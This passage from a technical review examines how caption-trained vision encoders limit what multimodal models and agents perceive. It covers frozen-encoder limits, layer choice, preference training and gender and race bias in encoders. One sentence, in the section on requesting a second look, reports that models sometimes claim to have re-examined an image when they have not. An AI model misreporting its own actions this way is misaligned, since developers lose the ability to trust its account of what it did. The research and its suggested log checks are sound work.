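The list greatly reduced invalid answers for most models, but distraction increased for nine of the ten. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since a model like LLaVA-1.6 could now name a button it had previously failed to identify. But GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 86.6% to 73.0%, which better perception can't explain. This suggests that the main problem is how the language model chooses an action. It doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause, because the models still received the screenshot, and the list also put the distracting option into words.

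Other text may help agents more than a list of buttons does. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites evidence that agents resist distractions better when they receive a page's accessibility tree as well as a screenshot. This tree is the structured description of the page that a browser provides for screen readers, and it includes the alt text of images. Alt text can therefore directly affect an agent that uses the tree, whatever the agent's encoder learned from captions.

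### The missing link between captions and actions

None of these studies traces a habit in captions through to an agent's action. Pouget and colleagues changed the training captions and measured what the encoder recognised, but didn't connect the encoder to an agent. The robot studies varied whether the encoder was trained and measured task success, but didn't change the original captions. Hundt and colleagues measured choices between people without varying either the captions or the encoder.

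A full test could train two encoders on the same images, one with captions that mention position and the other with captions that omit it. Researchers would then pair each encoder with the same language model and give both agents the same training on robot or screen tasks. They would do this once with the encoders frozen and once with them trainable, to see whether later training removes any difference caused by the captions. A similar experiment could vary how often captions link a group of people with an occupation. Researchers would have to record which person or object the agent chose, because a success rate wouldn't reveal a preference.

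## What training the language model can correct when the encoder is frozen

If a caption-trained encoder gives an agent a blind spot or a stereotype, the simplest remedy is to train the language model further while keeping the encoder frozen. Whether this works depends on what information the encoder's vectors contain.

### The limit for identical vectors

Suppose two photographs produce exactly the same encoder output, and the right answer to a question is yes for one and no for the other. The language model receives the same input both times, so it answers yes with the same probability $p$. Its average accuracy on the two photographs is

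$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

Training the connector or the language model cannot change this. If the model samples its two answers independently, it gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it never gets both right.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, state the limit more broadly: a model can't correctly answer a question that depends on information missing from the encoder's output. On an ordinary test, though, it can often guess. The highest accuracy any later model can reach on a question $q$ is

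$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a P(a\mid f(x),q)\right],$$

where $P(a\mid f(x),q)$ is how often $a$ is the right answer among images with the same encoder output as $x$. If 95% of the elephants that share an output are of ordinary size, a model that always says "ordinary" is right 95% of the time. The encoder can lose a detail with little effect on the average score, because the errors all fall on unusual cases.

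An encoder sometimes produces identical outputs for different images. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, so shrinking a photograph that is 3,360 pixels wide turns each 10-by-10 block of pixels into one. Two photographs that differ only in their small print can become the same image before the encoder processes them.

The patch tokens have room for more detail than the summary vector that CLIP compares with captions. The 576 tokens have 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 in total, which is more than the 338,688 colour values in the shrunken image. The summary vector has 768 numbers. Researchers find CLIP-blind pairs by comparing summary vectors, so the patch tokens of such a pair may still differ in ways that a language model can use.

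### The same encoder with a different reader

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP ViT-L/14 with multimodal models that use the same encoder with the same frozen weights. Each test pairs two images with two captions, such as "a mug to the left of a plate" and "a mug to the right of a plate". CLIP chose the caption whose vector was closest to the image's. The researchers asked the multimodal models whether the image matched each caption and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

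The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model matched both members correctly. Sets A and B contain photographs of household objects. LLaMA-3-V combines the encoder with a newer language model than LLaVA-1.5's.

| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaMA-3-V 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (set A) | 1.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| On or under (set A) | 23.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 |
| Left or right (set B) | 10.8 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
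| In front or behind (set B) | 7.8 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| MMVP, rewritten as captions | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On the left-right pairs in set A, CLIP was correct for 49.0% of individual images but got both images right in only 1.9% of pairs, so it nearly always chose the same caption for both photographs. LLaVA-1.5 got over 90% of the pairs right using patch tokens from the same encoder, so the encoder's vectors for the two photographs can't be identical, although CLIP answered as if they were.

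The MMVP result is less decisive. LLaMA-3-V's score of 50.0% shows that the patch tokens distinguish the images in many of the CLIP-blind pairs, but not whether they do so in the rest.

A model's score also depends on how researchers collect its answers. LLaVA-1.5 7B chose the right caption out of four for 69.9% of the photographs in set A, but it scored only 37.6% on Kamath and colleagues' spatial test, which appears to use the same photographs.

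To find out where the spatial information was, Li and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. One version received all the patch tokens and the other only the summary token. On the left-right pairs in set A, the version with patch tokens got 68.9% correct and the version with the summary token got 8.7%. The summary token may still contain some spatial information, but this training didn't teach the model to extract it.

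Better training data didn't improve CLIP's own accuracy, which stayed at 1.9% when Li and colleagues kept its image encoder frozen and fine-tuned the rest of the model on LLaVA-1.5's data. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when they added incorrect captions with words such as "left" and "right" swapped. Using patch tokens raised it to 9.7%, and adding codes for their positions raised it to 22.3%, still below chance.

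The researchers converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that, like CLIP, compares one image vector with one caption vector. It got 95.1% of pairs right when its language model received the question while producing the image vector, and none right without the question. A single vector that has to serve every purpose may leave out the mug's position, whereas a model given the question can extract it from the patch tokens.

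These experiments cover only one encoder and don't include a CLIP model trained from scratch on better data. They do show that training the parts after the encoder can correct failures to tell left from right, even though CLIP's own scores suggest that the encoder doesn't capture the difference.

### Taking vectors from earlier layers

The limit depends on which vectors the connector receives, so a developer can change $f$ by taking vectors from an earlier layer, without training the encoder. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the 23rd. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a small model of the same design 24 times, using a different layer each time.

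The first layer scored 8.0% on TextVQA, compared with 33.7% for layer 23. Layer 23 can't have done better by containing more information about the image, because each layer computes its vectors entirely from those of the layer before. Training on more examples of reading text didn't help the early layers, and layer 3 stayed at about 8%. The letters are almost certainly present in the early layers, but in a form that the connector and the language model didn't learn to use.

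Some middle layers did better on spatial tasks. On CVBench, a test of spatial relations, counting and depth, models scored 47.3% with features from layer 18 and 44.3% with features from layer 23. Layer 24 gave 46.7%, so some of the difference between layers 18 and 23 may be chance variation between training runs. The gap shrank to less than a point when the researchers added training data. They infer that layer 23 also contains the fine details, but a model needs more examples to learn to extract them.

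Combining layers 3, 18 and 23 improved results on nine of ten benchmarks. The score on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, rose from 35.3% to 49.2%, but the score on CVBench rose by only 0.3 points.

Larger language models also barely improved on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there. The researchers blame the quality of the visual features. That inference is weak because the language models all learned from the same examples and could all have learned to claim too much from them.

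### Models that do worse than their own encoders

Testing the encoder directly can show whether a model is failing to use information it has. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, gave multimodal models six visual tasks and then tried to solve the same tasks from the encoders' vectors alone. In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and the model has to choose the matching point from four in another view. For the direct test, the researchers chose the point whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point. They trained a small network to read the vectors for only one task, judging depth.

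The table shows the percentage correct for CLIP and for a multimodal model built on it. The last column gives the model's score when it received a blank image.

| Task | CLIP's vectors | Model | Model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in another view | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part of a similar object | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Part with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
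| Which picture matches in style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Which object is different | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most of these tasks, the model did about as well without the image as with it. The direct method still worked on vectors taken from the connector and from most layers of the language model, so those vectors still held the information needed for the tasks.

DINOv2's vectors beat CLIP's on five of the six tasks, but the model built on DINOv2 did no better than the others. Rankings of encoders inside multimodal models, such as Yang and colleagues', therefore partly measure how easily a language model can use each encoder's vectors.

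The comparison favours the direct method, which starts with the locations of the marked points, while the multimodal model first has to find the dots and their labels. *DepthLM* supports this objection. It reports that telling a model which pixel a question refers to is a bottleneck in depth estimation. Once the point was marked in the image, ordinary training on text answers brought multimodal models level with pure vision models.

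According to the paper, only the connector had been trained in Fu and colleagues' models, so the models also had little chance to learn to use the vectors. But they found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder for use with the language model.

They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable weights each time. Training the language model helped most on nearly every task. It also corrected the model's habit of favouring certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this habit by the total variation distance,

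$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-r(a)|,$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the model chooses letter $a$ and $r(a)$ is how often that letter is right. For matching parts of similar objects, the distance fell from 0.337 to 0.078 after training the language model, but rose to 0.393 after training the encoder.

Two other studies find unused information. According to *Blinded by Language*, multimodal models trail their own encoders by 10% to 15% on object recognition but do better on counting and relations. Some of the deficit may come from badly formatted answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) raised accuracy in four model families by masking the image to highlight the regions that the language model's deep layers attended to. This required no training, so the evidence must already have been available.

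### Four causes of a wrong answer

The right training depends on why the model failed. The table separates four causes, although a single mistake can have more than one.

| Cause | Typical sign | What training the language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors lack the information | No method of reading the vectors beats guessing on balanced pairs | Teach the model to abstain or get another image |
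| The model doesn't read the information | A simple test of the vectors succeeds where the model fails | Teach the model to use it |
| Expectations override the information | The answer stays the same when the image changes | Reward answers that depend on the image |
| The information brings an unwanted association | The answer changes with a person's group when it shouldn't | Teach the model not to use the association |

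Absence is the hardest to establish, because a failed test shows only that one way of reading the vectors didn't work.

### Teaching a model to use what it receives

Instruction tuning helps most when the encoder's output already contains the information but the language model doesn't use it. Adding short-answer questions to LLaVA-1.5's training greatly improved its perception score with the same encoder, while Kamath and colleagues' counting examples produced a much smaller gain.

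Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or actions, seems to work similarly. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) trained models on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. The models got better at the game and at answering questions about its images. After training, the deep layers of the language model attended more to the image tokens. Increasing this attention directly in the original model reproduced part of the improvement, so this part didn't require better image vectors.

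*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by swapping layers between models from before and after reinforcement learning. The consistent changes were in the middle and late layers of the language model, and visual perception didn't improve uniformly.

A developer can also add training examples that test perception. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.2% on seven benchmarks after training on perception and reasoning, and 64.0% after training on reasoning alone. Freezing the encoder made little difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from changes to other parts of the model. However, these were benchmarks for general models, and the encoder matters more in robot control.

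### When expectations override the image

A model can have the evidence and still answer as if it didn't. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known visual illusions so that the familiar answer was wrong, and many models still gave it. The paper attributes this partly to expectations learned from text, but also lists low resolution and poorly separated visual features as possible causes. So an unchanged answer alone doesn't show that the model had the right information.

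Stronger evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who changed only how LLaVA-1.5 selects the words in its answers. Giving the image more weight in that selection improved performance by 6%, about as much as adding a second encoder.

Preference training tries to correct the answers through examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to a question $q$ about an image $x$. Training lowers the loss

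$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,q)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,q)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,q)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's current probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives those from before the training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

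The model can lower this loss without using the image. For example, if the rejected answers tend to mention more objects than the preferred ones, it can mention fewer objects in every description.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SymMPO to prevent this. It takes two similar images and a good answer for each, then uses each answer as the rejected one for the other image, so the model can't get both comparisons right by following a general habit.

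The formal limit carries over to this part of SymMPO's loss. Let $d(x)$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ above, with the first image's answer as $y^+$ and the second's as $y^-$. For images $x$ and $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d(x))-\log\sigma(-d(x')).$$

If the encoder gives both images the same vectors, then $d(x)=d(x')$ and the loss can't fall below $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. It reaches that minimum when the model favours one answer over the other exactly as much as it did before training. This kind of training can teach a model to use a small difference between vectors, but it can't create a difference where there is none.

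The table compares preference methods applied to LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first column of results gives the percentage of descriptions with invented objects. The second gives the percentage of images for which the model answered every question correctly in HallusionBench, a test of illusions and misleading questions. AMBER contains questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. RLAIF-V and TPO are earlier methods that used different training data.

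| Training | Invented objects | HallusionBench images | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 11.6 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 7.8 | 71.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 9.9 | 5.5 | 72.7 |
| TPO | 5.0 | 11.3 | 82.2 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 13.6 | 82.6 |

DPO removed most of the invented objects but did not make the model more accurate on AMBER, and it did worse on the HallusionBench images. The model probably became more cautious in its descriptions rather than better at using the image. SymMPO's gain of nearly 11 points on AMBER is better evidence of improved use of the image. The HallusionBench differences involve few images, since 7.8% and 13.6% are 27 and 47 of 346.

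Models trained with SymMPO invented more objects in their descriptions than models trained with DPO. The researchers suspect the cause is their training data, which relied on another model's captions to judge which statements were correct. Those captions described the main objects and the general scene but often missed fine details. Gaps in captions can therefore affect a model twice, first when its encoder is trained and again during alignment fine-tuning.

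Standard reinforcement learning can also reward shortcuts, because it rewards a correct final answer even if the model ignored most of the images it was given. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that require several images. For three models, 75% to 85% of wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave from just one of the images, compared with about half for wrong answers chosen at random.

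Cho and colleagues changed the method so that words in an answer that depend on more than one image receive more of the reward or penalty. This raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than twice the improvement from any of five other methods on the same data. Larger models have the problem too. The best commercial model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on a set of especially hard questions.

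### Removing an unwanted association

An association bias may be easier to correct with a frozen encoder than a blind spot, because the language model has to discount a signal rather than find one. Suppose the vectors contain a score for "nurse" equal to $n+cz$, where $n$ reflects evidence such as a uniform, $z$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $c$ is the strength of the association. If the language model can also read $z$ separately, it can learn to subtract $cz$ and recover $n$. If it can't read $z$, as might happen when protective clothing hides most of the person, it can't separate the evidence from the association.

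In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), 22 open models identified the person's labelled gender in at least 95% of pictures on average. The researchers then asked the models whether the person had a certain personality trait or skill, or would suit a certain occupation. None of these could be inferred from the picture, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

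A trait counted as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between pictures of men and women. The models linked negative traits such as "arrogant" more with men. On occupations, the most biased models reproduced imbalances in the US workforce.

The researchers tried to remove these differences in five of the models by changing only the language model or its prompt. Their training loss was

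$$|p(\text{yes})-0.5|+|p(\text{no})-0.5|.$$

The table gives the average percentage of traits, skills and occupations that still showed a gender difference, counting only those that hadn't appeared in training. MMBench measures how much general ability remained.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| Written instruction to avoid bias | 80 | 40 | 41 | 53 |
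| Learned prompt | 14 | 2 | 15 | 24 |
| LoRA | 56 | 22 | 38 | 54 |
| Training the whole language model | 38 | 18 | 29 | 45 |

Training the language model considerably reduced the models' bias but also somewhat reduced their general ability. The learned prompt removed even more bias but made the models much less useful. Training nearly eliminated the differences in skills and occupations for InternVL2-8B, but it increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models.

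The loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each, which leaves none for "unsure", the only justified answer. The researchers chose this loss because the models rarely answered "unsure" to begin with. Training still made "unsure" more likely, probably because the researchers shuffled the order of the options. A loss that directly rewarded "unsure" would fit these questions better.

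This training didn't change the encoder's vectors, so the association may still affect tasks that the training didn't cover. The correction worked on new traits and occupations in the test, which shows that it generalises to similar multiple-choice questions. The researchers didn't test whether it would hold when an agent chooses between two job candidates.

Kavuri and colleagues corrected a different problem, unequal accuracy in recognising men and women. In one of their tests, training only PaliGemma 2's language model brought accuracy to 99%, with a gap of one percentage point between the two groups. The frozen encoder must have supplied nearly all the information needed for that test.

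Two other methods change the vectors or predictions that lead to an answer while the model is running, and can leave the encoder's weights alone. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) creates versions of an image's vectors that represent different social groups, then combines the model's predictions for them. It reports reducing bias by up to 47.97% with little loss of ability. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) attaches a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates vectors into components that people can try to interpret, and uses it to work on individual features.

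### When the information is missing

A larger language model may help little when the frozen vectors don't suit the task. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL and trained the remaining 7.6 billion parameters to control a robot. The model scored 25.5 on one simulated test, while a smaller version with 3.8 billion parameters, all of them trainable, scored 48.0. The frozen vectors may still have contained the positions the robot needed, but in a form too hard to learn from the available demonstrations.

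In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, freezing the encoder also reduced the match between a robot model's internal features and its movements by 41%, close to the 40% drop in success. Training the language model didn't make up for the difference in either study.

If information really is missing, the best a model can do with the same image is to say so. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above

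$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

For a balanced pair with identical vectors, that probability is one half, so the model should abstain whenever $c$ is greater than 1. Ordinary tests that don't penalize wrong answers encourage it to guess instead.

Even a well-trained model can't always tell when to abstain. In the elephant example, the typical answer is right 95% of the time, so answering scores better on average than abstaining unless a mistake loses more than 19 points. The model would confidently describe an unusually small elephant as ordinary in size, because nothing in its input shows that the animal is unusual. It can learn that it tends to be unreliable about size, but it still can't detect its error in this picture.

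The model can avoid the limit altogether by cropping or enlarging the images. Two images that produced the same vectors may then produce different ones, even though the encoder's weights haven't changed. Cropping is the obvious remedy when small print disappears because the image was too large.

Sometimes a smaller image works better. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content that people can see by stepping back or squinting. At full size, the vectors mostly captured background detail and the models missed the hidden content, but they reached human-level performance when the researchers shrank the images. A model trained to request such changes could recover information that further training would not extract from the original vectors.

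A request for a second look helps only if it produces a new encoder output. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes claim to have re-examined an image when they haven't. Developers who train an agent to take a second look should therefore check its logs for a new crop or camera image instead of relying on its description of what it did.

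## Changing the encoder itself

Training the language model can't restore information that a frozen encoder has lost, so some developers change the encoder. They can train it along with the language model, train it on different data or with a different objective, or do without a pretrained encoder. Most studies of these methods measure perception, but an encoder that preserves more detail can still carry the same stereotypes.

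### Training the encoder with the language model

If the encoder isn't frozen, errors in the model's answers change the encoder's weights too. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, tested whether the kind of training affects what the encoder learns. They combined SigLIP 2 encoders with Qwen2.5 language models and trained all the weights on about 3 million examples. They then continued training on 20,000 more examples, using either supervised training, which taught the model to reproduce the preferred answer to each question, or DPO, a preference training method that also shows the model a rejected answer.

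Preference training helped most on tasks that depend on visual detail. With a SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 encoder, it beat supervised training by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 points on other tasks that depend heavily on the image. The advantage was marginal on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

Better answers could have come from changes to the language model alone, so the researchers detached the encoders and tested them separately. A linear classifier on the encoder's features was up to 1.96 points more accurate on ImageNet after preference training than after supervised training. A small network that identified what each image patch showed also did better, by 1.08 points with a CLIP encoder. These are differences between the two kinds of training, so they don't show how much either one changed the encoder's original accuracy.

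Preference training also had more information to learn from because it used the rejected answers. Song and colleagues suggest adding negative examples to supervised training for a fairer comparison. They did find a similar advantage with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a model's answers relative to one another. The encoder from a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 1.93 points more accurate on ImageNet than one from a supervised model.

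To test the encoder more directly, the researchers froze each retrained version and connected it to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then trained only the new connector and the language model, using the same data each time. Both retrained encoders had gone through the joint training on 3 million examples. The table shows average scores on 16 benchmarks.

| Encoder | Original | Retrained, supervised | Retrained, with preferences |
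|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP So400m | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

The gains must come from the encoder, because nothing else differed. About two thirds of the gain for SigLIP 2 So400m came without preference training, so training with a language model mattered more than the choice of method. SigLIP 2 improved most at reading text and charts, where its score rose from 46.6 to 53.9, compared with a rise from 50.6 to 52.4 on other tasks that depend heavily on the image. The older CLIP ViT-L gained less on text and charts (2.7 points) than on the other tasks (5.6 points).

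The retrained vectors may contain more information, or the same information in a form that a language model can use more easily. The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B both to retrain the encoders and to test them, so some of the gain may not carry over to other language models. Retraining took 18 hours on eight H100 processors, which they estimate is less than 1% of the compute needed to pretrain an encoder.

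In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen encoder with a trainable one. Their model turns text, images, video and audio into single vectors for tasks such as search. Training the encoder raised the average score from 48.2 to 52.3, with a larger gain for images (44.4 to 50.1) than for documents (60.6 to 62.3). They describe the evidence on whether this helps multimodal language models as mixed. Their model may benefit more than most because the network after its encoder has only 271 million parameters and may be less able to make up for the encoder's unsuitable features.

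Neither comparison measured social bias. Kavuri and colleagues found that retraining only CLIP's image encoder on photographs that contradict gender stereotypes could eliminate the gap in how accurately the model identified men and women in pictures of a single person. Its average accuracy on those pictures was then 96%. An encoder without this gap can still place women closer to "nurse" than men.

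### Rebalancing the training data

In their audit of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues showed that the gender balance of a word's images predicts the encoder's bias for that word, but they didn't retrain a model on balanced data. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues did this with another web dataset, WebLI, in *CLIP the Bias* (2024). They removed about 10% of the image-text pairs so that gender was no longer correlated with occupation in the rest.

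Their algorithm gives each pair a probability $q$ of staying in the dataset. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, let $y$ be 1 if it involves a particular occupation, and let $\pi$ be the desired share of women. The algorithm looks for values of $q$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)]\approx 0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)y]\approx 0.$$

The first condition balances the dataset as a whole, and the second balances each occupation. Suppose 800 pairs show female nurses, 200 show male nurses, and the target is an even split. Keeping all the pairs with men and a random quarter of those with women satisfies the second condition for nurses. The researchers also tried balancing "proxies", such as computers and briefcases, because a model could learn to link an occupation with men through objects that often appear with both.

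They trained more than 150 models and measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a tendency to favour one gender when the image gives no evidence of either, so it is a default in the sense used earlier. Association bias is the difference in how strongly a model links an occupation with men and with women. They switched some models between original and balanced data partway through training, which showed how quickly each bias changes.

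Representation bias depended heavily on the data used last, even if only for the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of balanced fine-tuning can therefore correct representation bias while leaving most of the association bias in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

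They then trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balanced data. In the test, a model received one picture of a man and one of a woman and chose which showed, for example, a nurse. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
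|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so 65% of the time. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the largest gap. The remainder could come from mistakes in the automatic gender and occupation labels, or from associations that the algorithm didn't target. The balanced SigLIP data also included the proxies, which had weakened the correction of association bias in the smaller experiments.

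After balancing, this SigLIP model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and it got slightly better at matching images with captions. The smaller CLIP models had become worse at matching because balancing removed many pictures of people. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough on its own to make a model behave fairly.

Some of the improvement may be in the text encoder, which a multimodal model usually doesn't use. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found that the two encoders have different biases. CLIP's image vectors linked men with careers, while the typical biases in its text vectors were about race and the link between gender and science.

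### Captions written by models

Rebalancing reuses the original captions, so it can't add details that their writers left out. Many dataset builders now have multimodal models write new captions. Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Role-SynthCLIP*, note that such captions are often shallow or repetitive. They told a model to describe images from different viewpoints, such as a composition analyst's. A CLIP model trained on a million of the resulting pairs ranked the correct match first 64.1% of the time on COCO, 2.8 points more than a model trained on the best earlier set of synthetic captions, which had five million pairs.

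Synthetic captions can also make an encoder worse at some tasks. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), replacing captions written by social-media users with synthetic ones improved search but lowered accuracy in classifying videos. The paper's suspected cause is repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the video captions, and its remedy was to rewrite them with a language model. Accuracy may also have dropped because users name things that a captioning model can't identify.

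The limit on frozen encoders also applies to captioning models. If a captioning model's encoder gives two images the same vectors, the captions for both come from the same distribution. A new encoder trained on those captions gets no signal for separating the two images, so it can acquire the old encoder's blind spot. Better instructions help only with details the captioning model can detect. Kamath and colleagues got people to mention more of what they usually omit by asking for it, but a model asked for the position of an object it can't locate may make one up.

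Captioning models can also change the social associations in the text. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) measures whether generated captions exaggerate such associations. For race, the scores indicated that BLIP amplified them and that Florence and LLaVA reduced them, regardless of which of six text models computed the scores. Replacing web captions with generated ones could therefore strengthen or weaken a stereotype, depending on the captioning model.

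Automatically filtering the new captions can add another bias. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) tested several tools that score how well a caption fits an image, including one based on CLIP. It compared versions of 732 captions that differed in words about culture, price, gender or emotion. The CLIP-based score was lower on average for captions with "African" than for matched captions with "American" or "European". Compared with neutral wording, "expensive" lowered scores by about 4% to 6% and "cheap" raised them by 1% to 2%. Some of these drops may be correct, since a substituted word may not fit the picture. But a fixed score threshold would remove more captions with the lower-scoring words.

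### Predicting captions instead of matching them

A contrastive model can often match the caption "a mug to the left of a plate" to its image by recognising the mug and the plate. Generative training gives position a more direct role, because the model has to predict every word of the caption. For an image $x$ and a caption with words $t_1,\dots,t_L$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(t_k\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

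If the model can't tell whether "left" or "right" is correct, the best it can do is give each a probability of one half, which adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the loss. Representing the mug's position would remove most of this added loss, even if no other image in the dataset shows a mug and a plate. If the caption says only "a mug and a plate", neither kind of training rewards the model for representing position.

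Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*, trained an encoder called GenLIP this way. One transformer processes the image patches followed by the words of the caption. After training, they discard the parts that handle words and use the rest as a vision encoder. They report that GenLIP matches or beats strong encoders, including SigLIP 2, after training on 8 billion examples, while SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion. It does particularly well at reading text.

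This result doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the captions. The researchers trained GenLIP on Recap-DataComp-1B, about a billion web images with rewritten captions, and then on 39 million images with long captions. They also had to change how the transformer's attention works. Without that change, the model tended to compress the image into a few tokens and predict the caption from those, which made the remaining patch tokens less informative.

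*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* provides a more controlled comparison by pretraining the same encoder in four ways with equal compute: contrastive training, self-supervised training on images alone, and two versions of caption prediction. The encoders then continued training with a language model. As long as pretraining used no more than 15% of the total compute, the finished models performed similarly at answering questions about images. The pretraining objective may therefore matter most to developers who freeze the encoder afterwards.

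### Encoders trained without captions

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested whether an encoder can learn stereotypes from images alone. They used iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2, which learns to match altered views of the same image. Both were trained on ImageNet without captions or labels.

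The researchers used embedding association tests made entirely of images. To test the association between men and careers, for example, they measured how much closer pictures of men were to pictures of offices and business than to pictures of children and homes, and compared this with the same measure for pictures of women. They based 15 tests on known human biases, and at least one model showed the same bias in eight of them.

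A result counted if its p-value was below 0.1. With 15 tests on each of two models, about three results would pass by chance if neither model had any bias. At least 13 did. However, some of the image sets were very small. The test of how closely the models associate Black and white people with tools and weapons used six pictures of each group.

Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) ran the same tests on newer models in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*. The table combines results for Steed and Caliskan's two models with results for five models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset. The numbers are on the same standardised scale as $d$, and a positive number means the result goes in the direction named.

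| Encoder | Men with careers | Arab-Muslims with unpleasant things | Dark skin with unpleasant things | Black people with weapons | Insects with unpleasant things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2 | 0.74 | 1.06 | -0.19 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| iGPT, large | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| iGPT, small | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.31 | -1.11 | -0.55 |
| DINO | 0.38 | 1.20 | -0.13 | -0.88 | -0.12 |
| MSN | 0.14 | 1.24 | -1.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
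| BEiT | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.14 | -1.58 | -1.02 |
| MAE | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.96 | -1.30 | -1.15 |

All seven encoders linked men with careers and Arab-Muslims with unpleasant things, though some of these effects are small. The associations probably come from the photographs themselves, since pictures of men more often include suits and ties. Removing captions therefore doesn't remove every stereotype.

The results for skin colour and weapons change direction from one encoder to another, even among models trained on the same images. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the objective affects which biases a model learns. In the last column, BEiT, MAE and the small iGPT placed insects closer than flowers to pleasant things, the reverse of a nearly universal human preference. This suggests that, with so few images, the tests may also partly pick up similar colours or backgrounds.

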